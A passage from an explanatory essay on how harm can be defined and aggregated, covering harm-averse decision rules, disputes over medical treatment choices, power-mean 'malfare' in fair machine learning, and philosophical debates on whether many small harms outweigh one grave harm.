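This handles the policy for 1,000 people better than minimising harm does. Each person has an expected benefit of 9 and an expected harm of 0.1, so the policy is better than doing nothing if λ is below 89. If the default is to leave Billy alone and every life counts equally, killing him brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, which is unacceptable if λ is above 4. Any value between 4 and 89 therefore gives the answer most people would want in both cases. But λ is still an exchange rate, so with λ at 10, killing Billy would be wrong if it saved five patients but right if it saved twelve.

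Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never makes the trade, because whatever weight it gives to risk, either changing the stake or cancelling scores better. A harm-averse assistant never cancels, and makes the trade if λ is above about 12. Below that, it takes the riskiest option and multiplies the stake by 20.

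Richens and colleagues also applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to data from several randomised trials. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day without harm aversion and 17.3 with λ at 100. In this model, a dose somewhat below the usual optimum can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumption that the random part of a patient's symptoms would be the same at any dose, which no ordinary trial can check.

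### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example in the dispute between the two groups is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

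If the effects are independent of each other, 100 typical patients would fare as follows.

| Number of patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | recover | recover | recover |
| 10 | recover | recover | die |
| 24 | die | recover | recover |
| 6 | die | recover | die |
| 16 | die | die | recover |
| 4 | die | die | die |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the 10 patients who would have recovered if left alone. It also benefits 40 patients, compared with 30 for treatment 1, so the two treatments have the same net benefit. With any harm aversion above zero, treatment 1 is better.

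Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once and use being cured as the baseline. By their count, treatment 1 harms 16 patients, all of whom treatment 2 would have saved. Treatment 2 harms all 20 patients who die after taking it, because it kills them before the disease can.

The difference between 16 and 20 comes from the four patients in the bottom row, who would have died whatever the doctor did. If a treatment caused a death only when another option would have prevented it, treatment 2 would also harm 16 patients. The baseline is being cured, and no patient can do better than that, so on this simpler view of causation equal recovery rates mean equal harm. Beckers and colleagues' explanation of the doctors' preference therefore depends on deaths that no choice of treatment could have prevented.

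#### Options that nobody chooses

If treatment 2 did not exist, treatment 1 would harm nobody on either account, since the 16 patients would have died without it. Once treatment 2 becomes available, treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients on Beckers and colleagues' account, even if no doctor ever prescribes treatment 2 and nothing changes for the people who take treatment 1.

Under the sum rule, and with the simpler view of causation, adding an option doesn't change how the original options rank. If the new option raises the best outcome available to someone, it adds the same amount to the harm each original option does them. Rules based on the largest harm are less stable. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a baseline of 100, and their well-being under three options is as follows.

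| Option | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 80 |
| Y | 80 | 40 |
| Z | 100 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, X harms Ann by 30 and Y harms Bob by 40, so the minimax rule picks X. Adding Z raises Ann's harm to 50 under X and 20 under Y, because Z would give her 100. Bob's harm under Y is still 40, so the minimax rule switches to Y. Z harms Bob by 80 and is the worst of the three. This switch violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the violation comes from how the harms are calculated, before any aggregation rule is applied.

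Richens and colleagues object that doctors don't talk about harm in this way. Doctors call a drug less effective if it works less well than a rival, and harmful only if patients do worse on it than on a placebo. Measures such as the number needed to harm, which is the number of patients treated for each additional bad outcome, compare treated patients with a control group.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, refusing to treat anyone harms nobody, so it would be preferable to treatment 2 even though 30 more patients in every 100 would die. This is a strong objection to minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues also count welfare. On their formula, treatment 2 scores 80 − 10λ and no treatment scores 50, so treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3.

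The default can also vary with the question. If a doctor has a duty to give treatment 1 but gives nothing, Richens and colleagues would use treatment 1 as the default, so the omission harms 30 patients in 100. For a passing stranger with no such duty, the default is to do nothing, so the stranger harms nobody. This seems right in both cases, but it means we have to decide what someone owes others before we can measure how much they harmed them, much as we did for Billy.

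### Harm that would have happened anyway

The two groups also disagree about causation. Richens and colleagues normally ask whether the person would have been better off under the default. Beckers and colleagues use a more elaborate test, developed by Halpern, that lets us hold some facts fixed while imagining the alternative. To support it, they describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone there. The refugees would have died either way, but it seems obvious that the drone harmed them. If we hold fixed that the rebels didn't attack, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so the test correctly counts it as harm.

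Richens and colleagues reply with a case where the same test gives the wrong answer. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved him, so by this test the officer harmed him by staying on the bank.

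Their own solution for cases like the drone is to count only some of an action's effects, such as the direct harm of the bombing but not its forestalling of the rebels. Richens and colleagues use two cases to show that causal structure alone can't settle when to do this. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, a woman shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the woman didn't. They conclude that there are two kinds of harm and that one has to specify which is meant.

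They also show that although the rival formula never lets five other people's lives offset Billy's death, it does let gains cancel harms when both happen to the same person. Bob starts with $1, Alice steals some money from him, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount, so he ends up with $1 again. If that is his baseline, Alice has done him no harm, because the formula depends only on where he ends up relative to it. One could set the baseline higher, but it would have to rise with whatever amount Alice decided to steal.

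Another objection is that the method can be impractical. The computation needed to check every alternative action, and every set of facts that might be held fixed, can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The method as stated also cannot handle a continuous range of drug doses. Beckers and colleagues accept the point about computation but expect most real cases to involve only a few variables with a few possible values.

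### Should doctors count harm separately?

Much the same disagreement has arisen in precision medicine, which tries to match treatments to individual patients. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) defend the standard rule of treating a patient if people like them recover more often with the treatment than without it. The difference between the two recovery rates is the average treatment effect. According to Dawid and Senn, the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors to also consider the share of patients who benefit from treatment because they would recover only with it, and the share who are harmed because they would recover only without it.

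The average treatment effect is the share of people the treatment benefits minus the share it harms, so the standard rule gives the two shares equal weight. Beckers and colleagues point out that Mueller and Pearl's approach in effect gives more weight to the share harmed, which is harm aversion with no treatment as the default.

A trial cannot measure the share of patients a treatment saves or the share it harms. Suppose 49 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 21 per cent without it. The treatment might save 28 patients in every 100 and harm none, or it might save 49 and harm 21, so that everyone who would have recovered without it dies of it. The trial results would be the same in both cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. The trial can establish only that the share harmed is between 0 and 21 per cent.

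Data on patients who chose for themselves can narrow this range. In one of Mueller and Pearl's examples, which Dawid and Senn rework, men and women both have the recovery rates just given. Outside the trial, 70 of every 100 men choose the treatment, and 49 of them recover. The other 30 decline it, and 21 of them recover. Only 49 men in 100 recover when all are treated, and the men who choose the treatment account for all 49, so none of the men who decline it would recover if treated. By the same reasoning, none of the men who choose it would recover without it. The treatment therefore saves 49 men in 100 and harms 21. Among every 100 women, 70 choose the treatment and 19 of them recover, while 21 of the 30 who decline it recover. By the same arithmetic, the treatment saves 28 women in 100 and harms none.

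Suppose a doctor counts each harm three times as heavily as each benefit. For men, the weighted harm is 63 (3 times 21), which exceeds the benefit of 49, so the doctor treats none of them and only 21 per cent recover. Under the standard rule, the doctor would treat them all and 49 per cent would recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how the first policy could be ethical, and they call the whole approach "dangerously misguided".

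But on the same figures, another policy does better than either. If the doctor asks each man whether he wants the treatment and does as he wishes, 70 per cent recover. Following women's wishes gives 40 per cent recovery, so it is better to treat them all. Dawid and Senn agree that doctors should use a patient's own preference if they can find it out. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, prove more generally that data on patients' own choices improve treatment decisions in exactly the cases where the data raise the minimum share of patients that the treatment must be harming. Even someone who gives harm no extra weight therefore has a reason to estimate it, because a large share of harmed patients shows that the treatment suits some people and not others.

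Such estimates depend on the strong assumption that the patients in the trial and those who chose for themselves are alike, including in how many of them want the treatment. Dawid and Senn doubt that this ever holds. They cite a large arthritis trial with two sub-studies of nearly identical design, in which patients taking the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different results depending on their sub-study. The standard rule is more robust because it only requires knowing which option is better, not by exactly how much.

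Even with ideal data, the share of people harmed can usually be narrowed only to a range. Sarvet and Stensrud note that several accepted decision rules, such as preparing for the worst case or minimising the largest possible regret, can then lead to different treatments, however much data one collects. No one can check afterwards whether the choice was right, because it is almost never possible to know that a patient who died would otherwise have lived.

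Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether "first, do no harm" supports counting harm separately. Two drugs may have the same death rate even though some patients would die only on the first and others only on the second. A doctor who prescribes either follows accepted standards of care, so the maxim can't forbid every treatment that some patients would have been better off without. They suggest a different definition, under which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same known characteristics do worse on it on average. Avoiding harm in that sense never conflicts with the standard rule.

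Sarvet and Stensrud say they favour neither side, but they warn that if policymakers give extra weight to harm, in general "more people will die". For Dawid and Senn, the loss of recoveries is the decisive argument. On its own, that argument would also justify killing Billy, because a hospital that cared only about the number of survivors would do so. A better argument for the standard rule applies when doctors cannot tell the men apart. No man then knows whether the treatment would save or harm him, so each has reason to prefer a 49 per cent chance of recovery to a 21 per cent chance. Billy knows that he would die and has nothing to gain, so giving extra weight to harm is easier to defend in his case than in theirs.

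## How can a rule give extra weight to the people harmed most?

A rule can give extra weight to the people harmed most by counting each further unit of a person's harm more heavily than the last. The sum of squares, which picks option B in the seven-person example, works this way. Cutting person 1's harm under option A from 60 to 59 lowers the score by 119, but cutting person 3's harm under option B from 30 to 29 lowers it by only 59.

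The moral view behind such rules is prioritarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit did much to develop. Prioritarians hold that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, even when the benefit is the same size. If a painkiller would relieve two patients equally, they would give it to the one who is suffering more. This goes beyond the point that a hundred dollars does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Prioritarianism also differs from valuing equality, because a person's priority depends on how badly off they are, whatever happens to anyone else. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in the equality of option D, which harms all seven people by 60.

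The transfer principle captures only part of this view. Even the sum rule satisfies it, and the principle doesn't determine how much extra weight the people harmed most should get.

### Deriving the power means

Cousins derives the power means, a family of rules, from his axioms for overall harm, or malfare. A utilitarian could accept all of these axioms, because the family includes the sum rule.

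The derivation begins with monotonicity (the Pareto principle stated for harm), continuity and separability. Under separability, what persons 4 to 7 suffer cannot affect how much extra harm to person 2 would cancel out a 5-point reduction for person 3. The economists Gérard Debreu and William Gorman proved that, with three or more people, any ranking that meets these conditions comes from scoring each person's harm separately and adding up the scores. Symmetry, Cousins's name for anonymity, then requires the same scoring function f for everyone.

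Scale independence determines the shape of f. It means that multiplying all harms by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so it makes no difference whether we measure lost time in hours or minutes. Give an unharmed person a score of 0, and suppose that one harm of 60 is exactly as bad as three harms of 30, so that f(60) is three times f(30). Halving every harm must preserve this comparison, so f(30) is three times f(15), and so on down the scale. The score triples whenever the harm doubles. Tripling the harm must also multiply the score by some fixed factor, and so must any other change of scale. The only continuous functions that behave like this are powers:

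f(x) = xᵖ

Here p is about 1.58, because 2 to the power p is 3. If nobody's harm is zero, logarithms and negative powers also satisfy the axioms, but the transfer principle will exclude them.

Two more axioms turn the added scores into an amount of harm. Multiplying every harm by some number must multiply overall harm by the same number, and if everyone suffers a harm of 1, overall harm must be 1. The result is the power mean:

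malfare = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Taking the average and the root doesn't change how options rank in a fixed population, but it gives malfare the same unit as individual harm. When p is 2, malfare under A is 22.7, so A is as bad as harming each of the seven people by 22.7.

The transfer principle requires p to be at least 1. If p is above 1, the last unit of a large harm adds more to the score than the last unit of a small one, so moving a unit of harm from the more harmed person to the less harmed one is an improvement. At p = 1 the move changes nothing, and below 1 it makes things worse.

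| p | Malfare of A | Malfare of B | Malfare of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8.6** | 9.3 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 22.7 | **17.4** | 18.9 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 21.5 | **20.7** |
| 10 | 49.4 | 29.4 | **23.6** |

A has the least malfare when p is below about 1.13, B when p is between about 1.13 and 2.6, and C when p is higher. As p grows without limit, malfare approaches the largest harm and the rule becomes minimax.

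These thresholds are easier to understand as trade-offs. One harm of 60 counts as much as 2ᵖ harms of 30. A is therefore best for anyone who thinks one harm of 60 is as bad as fewer than about 2.2 harms of 30, B for anyone who puts the number between 2.2 and 6, and C for anyone who puts it above 6.

A later paper, *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023), derives the same family from weaker axioms. Its transfer axiom requires only that some transfer of harm, however small, from the worst-harmed person to the least-harmed person makes things no worse. Together with the other axioms, this implies the full transfer principle, which approves every equalising transfer. Somebody who thinks the full principle is too egalitarian must therefore reject the weaker axiom too, or give up another one.

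Cousins shows that a power mean equals the ordinary average multiplied by a factor that depends only on how unequally the harm is distributed. This factor comes from an inequality measure called the Atkinson index. With p at 2, the factor is 2.65 for A, 1.88 for B and 1.32 for C, and it would be 1 if everyone suffered the same harm.

### Counting losses or counting gains

Economists usually apply these axioms to welfare, where the transfer principle requires p to be at most 1. Subtracting each harm from some maximum and maximising the resulting welfare is equivalent to minimising malfare in two cases. Minimising total harm is the same as maximising total welfare, and minimising the largest harm is the same as maximising the lowest welfare. The equivalence fails for every power in between.

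Suppose two groups of equal size use a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "will not". Classifier X gets 60 per cent of the first group's cases wrong and none of the second's. Classifier Y gets 35 per cent wrong in one group and 30 per cent in the other. With p at 2, Y has lower malfare, because 0.35² + 0.30² is about 0.21 and 0.60² is 0.36. We can also subtract each error rate from 1 to get the accuracy for each group, then maximise the geometric mean of the accuracies. This is the power mean with p at 0, also called Nash welfare. Multiplying the two accuracies gives 0.40 for X and 0.455 for Y, so Y is better again.

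Now suppose better data reduce all four error rates to a tenth. Y still has the lower malfare, because of scale independence. But the product of the accuracies is now 0.94 for X and 0.936 for Y, so the welfare rule favours X, which makes all its errors in one group. An error rate of 6 per cent is twice as high as one of 3 per cent, but the corresponding accuracies, 94 and 97 per cent, are nearly the same. When errors are rare, a welfare rule applied to accuracy therefore behaves much like a simple average.

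The maximum is also an arbitrary choice. If we subtract each harm in the seven-person example from a maximum and multiply the results, B is better than A when the maximum is below 210, and A is better when it is higher. Cousins proves that as the maximum rises, every power mean ends up ranking options by the ordinary average. Some common measures of error, such as the squared difference between a prediction and the true value, have no upper limit, so there is no natural maximum.

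None of this makes malfare the better concept in general, and Cousins doesn't claim that it is. Welfare is better suited to a program that learns by collecting rewards, because such a program produces gains. But choosing between the two also affects how much priority the worse-off group gets, even if the numbers contain the same information.

### Weighting harms by rank

A rank-weighted rule weights each person's harm by their position in the order from most harmed to least harmed, rather than by the size of the harm, as a power mean does. A simple version for n people multiplies the largest harm by n, the next largest by n − 1, and so on down to 1 for the smallest, then adds the results. Economists call such rules generalised Gini rules. The simple version gives nearly the same ranking as multiplying total harm by 1 plus the Gini index.

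With all seven people counted, A scores 7 × 60 = 420, B scores 7 × 35 + 6 × 30 = 425, and C scores 550, so A is narrowly best. But the comparison between A and B depends on how many of persons 4 to 7 are counted, even though neither option harms them. If we leave out two of them, A scores 300 and B scores 295, so B is better than A. In general, with n people counted, A scores 60n and B scores 65n − 30. B is better when n is less than six, they tie at six, and A is better when n is more than six.

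Adding unharmed bystanders therefore reverses the ranking, which breaks separability. Each bystander raises the weight of everyone above them by 1, which adds 60 to A's score and 65 to B's. In a large population, the weights near the top are almost equal, such as 1,000 and 999, so the rule ranks A and B as the sum rule does. Anyone who adopts the rule to protect the worst-harmed person must first decide whether to count the residents of a street, a city or a country, and in this example the protection weakens as more people are counted.

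This version also fails replication invariance. A and B tie with six people, but with ten copies of each person, B is better by 33,075 to 33,300. Using odd numbers as weights (13, 11, 9 and so on for seven people) solves this problem, but adding a bystander still reverses the ranking, from B being better with six people to A being better with seven.

Rank-weighted rules give up separability, but they have the advantage of needing no fixed zero. Adding 150 to everyone's harm adds the same amount to every option's score, so the ranking of options stays the same, whereas under the sum of squares it can change. Deschamps and Gevers's theorem leaves only leximin and close relatives of the sum rule when there is no fixed zero, but it assumes separability, so it doesn't exclude rank-weighted rules. These rules are worth considering when people can compare both levels of harm and differences in harm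 but can't say where harm begins.

Cousins sets these rules aside because they violate at least one of his axioms. But Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) point out in *To Pool or Not To Pool* that the generalised Gini rules follow from their own set of axioms, and so do rules that mix the average with the worst-off person's position. In the example, suppose a mixed rule gives the largest harm a weight of ρ and the average the rest. A is best if ρ is below about 0.03, B if ρ is between about 0.03 and one third, and C if ρ is higher. Since all three kinds of rule can be derived from axioms, such a derivation is no reason to prefer power means. The choice depends on which axioms one is willing to give up, and for many purposes it is hard to justify letting unaffected people decide the result.

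### When priority depends on the situation

Doctors normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster they may give scarce equipment to those most likely to survive. Under New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic, for example, the main aim of allocating ventilators was to save the most lives. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, propose a welfare rule in which the priority given to the worst off depends on how well society is doing overall.

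A fixed threshold for declaring a crisis can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator, which would double either patient's chance of survival. Without it, one has a 10 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent. In a crisis, when overall welfare is below 40 per cent, the hospital maximises the average chance. Otherwise, it helps the worst-off patient. If it treats the stronger patient, overall welfare is the average chance, 55 per cent, so there is no crisis and it should have helped the weaker one. If it helps the weaker patient, overall welfare is the worst-off patient's chance, 20 per cent, so there is a crisis and it should have treated the stronger one.

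Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that sets the priority to be the same as the level that results from it. In their simplest version,

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

where v is both overall welfare, between 0 and 1, and the weight on the worst-off person. Solving for v gives average / (1 + average − minimum). Treating the stronger patient scores 0.55 / 1.45 = 0.38, and treating the weaker one scores 0.35 / 1.15 = 0.30, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator.

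With more patients and more ventilators, the answer can change. Suppose 17 of 100 patients are vulnerable and have the 10 per cent chance, while the rest have the 50 per cent chance. The paper proves that the best policy is always to treat as many patients of one type as possible before treating any of the other.

| Ventilators | Treated first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance of survival | Overall welfare |
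|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Vulnerable | 61.4 | 20% | **0.434** |
| 50 | Stronger | 68.2 | 10% | 0.431 |
| 20 | Vulnerable | 46.4 | 20% | 0.367 |
| 20 | Stronger | 53.2 | 10% | **0.372** |

The vulnerable patients go first when there are 50 ventilators but not when there are 20. This matches the guidelines but is harder to defend than it looks, because in both cases giving them priority doubles the chance of survival for the same 17 people and reduces the expected number of survivors by 6.8. One of the 17 could reasonably ask why that reduction was acceptable with 50 ventilators but too large with 20.

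The formula also gives priority only to whoever is worst off, not to vulnerable patients as a group. If there were 16 ventilators, at least one of the 17 patients would go without, and the lowest chance would stay at 10 per cent whatever the hospital did. Helping the other 16 would then count only through the average, which favours the stronger patients.

In their model, Echenique and colleagues replace scale independence with an axiom they call increasing inequality aversion. Under this axiom, if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must still be better when everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion. They defend the change with a story from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. After the strikes of May 1968 in France, a settlement raised all pay by 13 per cent, so labourers on £80 a month got about £10 more and executives on £800 got about £100 more. Inequality was unchanged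 on any scale-independent measure, but radical students felt that it had increased.

Reversing the axiom gives the worst off more priority in bad times. Echenique and colleagues think this fits incomes better. People might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to one of $95,000 and one of $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. If all the incomes doubled, they might prefer the unequal pair. During the 1997 financial crisis, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest pupils, which also fits the reversed axiom. Echenique and colleagues prove a representation theorem for each direction, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either one. A planner still has to decide whether priority for the worst off should rise or fall in bad times, and how fast, which takes more judgement than choosing a single value of p.

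### Training a classifier on malfare

Cousins developed malfare for machine learning. A training algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everybody, so a small group has little influence. Training on malfare minimises a power mean of the average losses within each group, usually weighting each group by its share of the population. With those weights, setting p to 1 gives ordinary training, and a higher p gives more influence to groups with high losses.

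Many engineers instead require a model to have similar error rates for every group. A model with error rates of 25 per cent in both groups meets that requirement, while one with 10 and 20 per cent may not, even though both groups are better off with it. Because malfare is monotonic, it can never be lower for the first model than for the second.

Cousins tested the method on the Adult data set, a standard benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It covers five racial groups, and 85 per cent of the people in it are white. Ordinary training did worst for small and traditionally marginalised groups. As p rose from 1 to 32, losses generally increased for white and Asian-Pacific-Islander people and fell for the others. The Black group, 9.6 per cent of the population, improved most at first. The Native American group, less than 1 per cent of the population, started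 with even higher losses and improved sharply at higher values of p.

In the test, some of the improvement for small groups did not carry over from the training data to new cases, and this overfitting got worse as p rose. With only about 400 people in a group, a model can fit their particular records without learning anything that holds for others like them. Cousins's supplementary experiments on race and gender showed similar trade-offs. In his later papers, he tests the theory only on synthetic data, so there is still little evidence from real data.

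#### How much data it takes

Malfare has a statistical advantage that holds for every p of at least 1. If the estimated loss of each group is wrong by no more than 0.05, then estimated malfare is also wrong by no more than 0.05. Cousins uses this to prove that, for one given model, the error in estimated malfare is at most

r × √(ln(2g/δ) / 2m)

with probability 1 − δ, where r is the largest possible loss, g is the number of groups and m is the number of people sampled from each. With five groups, losses between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, 400 people per group give a margin of 0.08, and 10,000 give 0.016. The value of p doesn't appear in the formula. The margin is wider if one uses the same data to choose among many models.

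Welfare has no such guarantee. Suppose everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while in a second group either nobody does or one person in a hundred does, and the rest have 0. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the group averages is either 0 or 0.1, a gap ten times as large as the difference in the second group's average. Even if one person in a hundred has a utility of 1, a sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37 per cent chance of including no such person, so we can't reliably distinguish the two cases from a sample of that size. If the second group's weight is a tenth, the gap grows to 0.63. In the 2023 paper, Cousins proves that maximising welfare is still possible with enough data, but the amount needed can grow exponentially as p or the smallest group's weight approaches 0.

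Cousins calls the general goal fair-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when a program can learn from examples. A type of model is fair-PAC learnable if, with any chosen probability, some algorithm can find a model whose malfare is within any chosen margin of the best possible. The amount of data the algorithm needs may depend on the margin, the probability, the number of groups and the complexity of the model, but that amount must be enough for every value of p and every distribution of data.

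If some model makes no errors on any group, fair-PAC learning is easy. To keep the error rate below 5 per cent in each of five groups, one can train a model in the ordinary way on an equal mixture of the groups until the average error is below 1 per cent. Even if all the errors fall on one group, that group's error rate is still below 5 per cent.

This trick fails when the groups' interests conflict. Suppose one group always wants answer a, the other always wants b, and we want the worse-off group to do as well as possible. The best solution is to give each answer half the time. Ordinary training on a weighted mixture gives only a or only b when one group has more weight. With equal weights, every solution scores equally well, so training may not produce an even split. An algorithm therefore has to minimise malfare directly. Cousins proves that for tasks such as sorting cases into two categories,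 fair-PAC learning is possible whenever ordinary learning is, although it may take more computing time. It is not yet known whether this is true of every learning task.

The formula above also gives small groups wider error margins than necessary. Cousins and colleagues point out that when all groups share one model, data from the large groups already exclude most of the models that training could produce. The small group's data only have to distinguish between the remaining models, which leaves less room for overfitting. Cousins and colleagues use this to prove tighter error margins, which they confirm in simulations.

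#### What group averages hide

This method gives priority to badly served groups, so a badly harmed person in a group that does well on average gets none. If persons 1, 4, 5 and 6 of the seven-person example form one group and persons 2, 3 and 7 form another, the groups' average harms are 15 and 0 under A, 0 and 21.7 under B, and 18.8 and 8.3 under C. A now has the lowest malfare for every p of at least 1, although it harms one person more than B or C harms anyone. Raising p cannot help person 1, because averaging with three unharmed people has already reduced person 1's harm from 60 to 15.

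Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal harm that is hidden in the results for larger ones. *M²FGB* (2025), which presents a training method of that name, applies the minimax rule to subgroups that combine attributes such as race and gender, since a model can treat men and women alike, and racial groups alike, and still fail the women of one race. But smaller subgroups leave less data on each. By Cousins's formula, the margin for 4,000 people is 0.09 when they are split into ten groups and 0.32 when they are split into a hundred, which is too wide to be of much use. There currently seems to be no way to protect every individual and also know that the protection will hold on new data.

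Sometimes the choice of p has no effect. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit for fairness, reports an earlier observation that flexible models, such as deep neural networks, tend to be about as good for each group as they can be. If one model is the best available for every group, it minimises malfare whatever the value of p. The choice matters again if the groups also depend on the correct answer, for example by separating women who are ill from women who are healthy. Before arguing about p, developers could check whether any group would do better with its own model.

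Some groups also have higher losses simply because their cases are harder to predict. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses a rule from bargaining theory that compares the share of its possible improvement each group achieves. Suppose a baseline model has a loss of 0.40 for each of two groups, and the lowest achievable losses are 0.10 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. New model A has losses of 0.20 and 0.37, and new model B has losses of 0.35 and 0.355. Minimising the largest loss favours model B, although it gives up most of the first group's possible gain to lower the second group's loss by a further 0.015. Relative improvement favours model A, which achieves at least 60 per cent of the possible gain for each group, while model B achieves only 17 per cent for the first group.

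For two groups, the paper derives several properties of this rule from a classic bargaining theorem. For example, changing the units of one group's losses doesn't change the result, so losses don't have to be comparable between groups. But the result does depend on the best model available for each group, even if nobody would use that model for everyone. The rule also treats closing 60 per cent of a tiny gap as equal to closing 60 per cent of a huge one, which is hard to accept if the losses represent serious harm.

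### What determines p?

The obvious objection to power means is that the axioms allow any p of at least 1, so in the seven-person example they can justify any of the three options, depending on p. In the 2023 paper, Cousins agrees that the theory doesn't single out one ideal of fairness and accepts that people's moral values may differ on this.

Stronger axioms narrow the range of p only a little. If shifting harm from the worst-harmed person to the least-harmed one must make things strictly better, then p cannot be 1. If every equalising transfer must be a strict improvement, then p cannot be infinite either, because transfers that don't involve the worst-harmed person make no difference under minimax. But p can still be 1.1, 2 or 3, which select A, B and C respectively.

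For welfare, Cousins finds axioms that restrict p more. One requires overall welfare to fall to zero as any group's welfare does, which holds only if p is at most 0. This axiom limits the damage from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much enjoyment from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. However, someone with utilitarian sympathies can adopt the opposite axiom, which requires p to be above 0. Either axiom mostly restates a view about priority that its supporters already hold.

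A more practical reply is that engineers can build and test a training system before anyone chooses p, because the guarantees of fair-PAC learning cover every p of at least 1. They can leave the value to whoever has the authority to set it. But somebody still has to set it, and leaving p at 1 because ordinary training does so is also a choice.

Trade-offs between harms of different sizes offer a way to do this. Someone who thinks one harm of 60 is as bad as three harms of 30 must accept a p of about 1.58, and therefore B. The same p implies that one harm of 60 is as bad as about 5.7 harms of 20, or 17 harms of 10. If they reject those figures, no power mean fits their judgements, and they should reconsider either their first answer or one of the axioms, most likely scale independence. The answers also apply only to the scale used in the question, since squaring all the harms would halve the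 p that fits the answers.

A rough answer may be enough, because anyone who thinks one harm of 60 is as bad as three, four or five harms of 30 will choose B.

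## Can many small harms outweigh one grave harm?

Enough small harms outweigh a grave one under every power mean except minimax. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks this is sometimes plainly wrong. In an example that Sakamoto quotes, electrical equipment has fallen on a man in a television station's transmitter room. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks, but nobody can free him without taking a World Cup match off the air for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

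Suppose the harm to Jones is 60 and missing fifteen minutes of football is a harm of 0.001. Under the sum rule, we should leave Jones where he is if more than 60,000 people are watching. Under a power mean, the audience would have to exceed 3.6 billion when p is 2, and 216 trillion when p is 3. A power mean with a high enough p therefore favors rescuing Jones for any real audience. But it still makes his rescue depend on the number of viewers, which Scanlon thinks is irrelevant.

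Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends the opposite view with a harsher example. A vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills one innocent person. Norcross argues that some finite number of these headaches would be worse than the death. He is addressing consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes and so have to decide which outcome is worse. People who think such a killing is wrong whatever its results can refuse to kill without comparing the harms.

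### From headaches to a death

Norcross's argument moves up a scale of injuries. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but not worse than billions of them. Similarly, a broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. The comparisons continue through graver injuries up to mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. Suppose "worse than" is transitive, so that an outcome worse than a second one is also worse than anything the second is worse than. Then enough headaches are worse than one death. In a shorter version, Norcross argues that if ten billion headaches are worse than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are worse than one death, then ten billion headaches are worse than one death.

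One way to resist the argument is to deny one of its comparisons, most likely the last. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He thinks it is even less plausible to deny a comparison between lesser harms.

In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer rejects two ways of adding harms that would stop many small harms from outweighing a grave one. One is to treat a death as infinitely bad, but then two deaths are no worse than one. The other is to put a ceiling on the total badness of each kind of harm, so that headaches never add up to a death. But as the number of severe disabilities grows, the ceiling means that each further case eventually adds less to the total than a single headache would, so in a large enough disaster the rule would cure one headache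 rather than prevent one more severe disability.

Saying that deaths and headaches are incomparable doesn't help people who object to killing one person to stop many headaches. Norcross points out that if neither outcome is better than the other, then killing the person and letting the headaches continue are either both permissible or both forbidden. Most of these objectors think that the killing is wrong and that letting the headaches continue is permissible.

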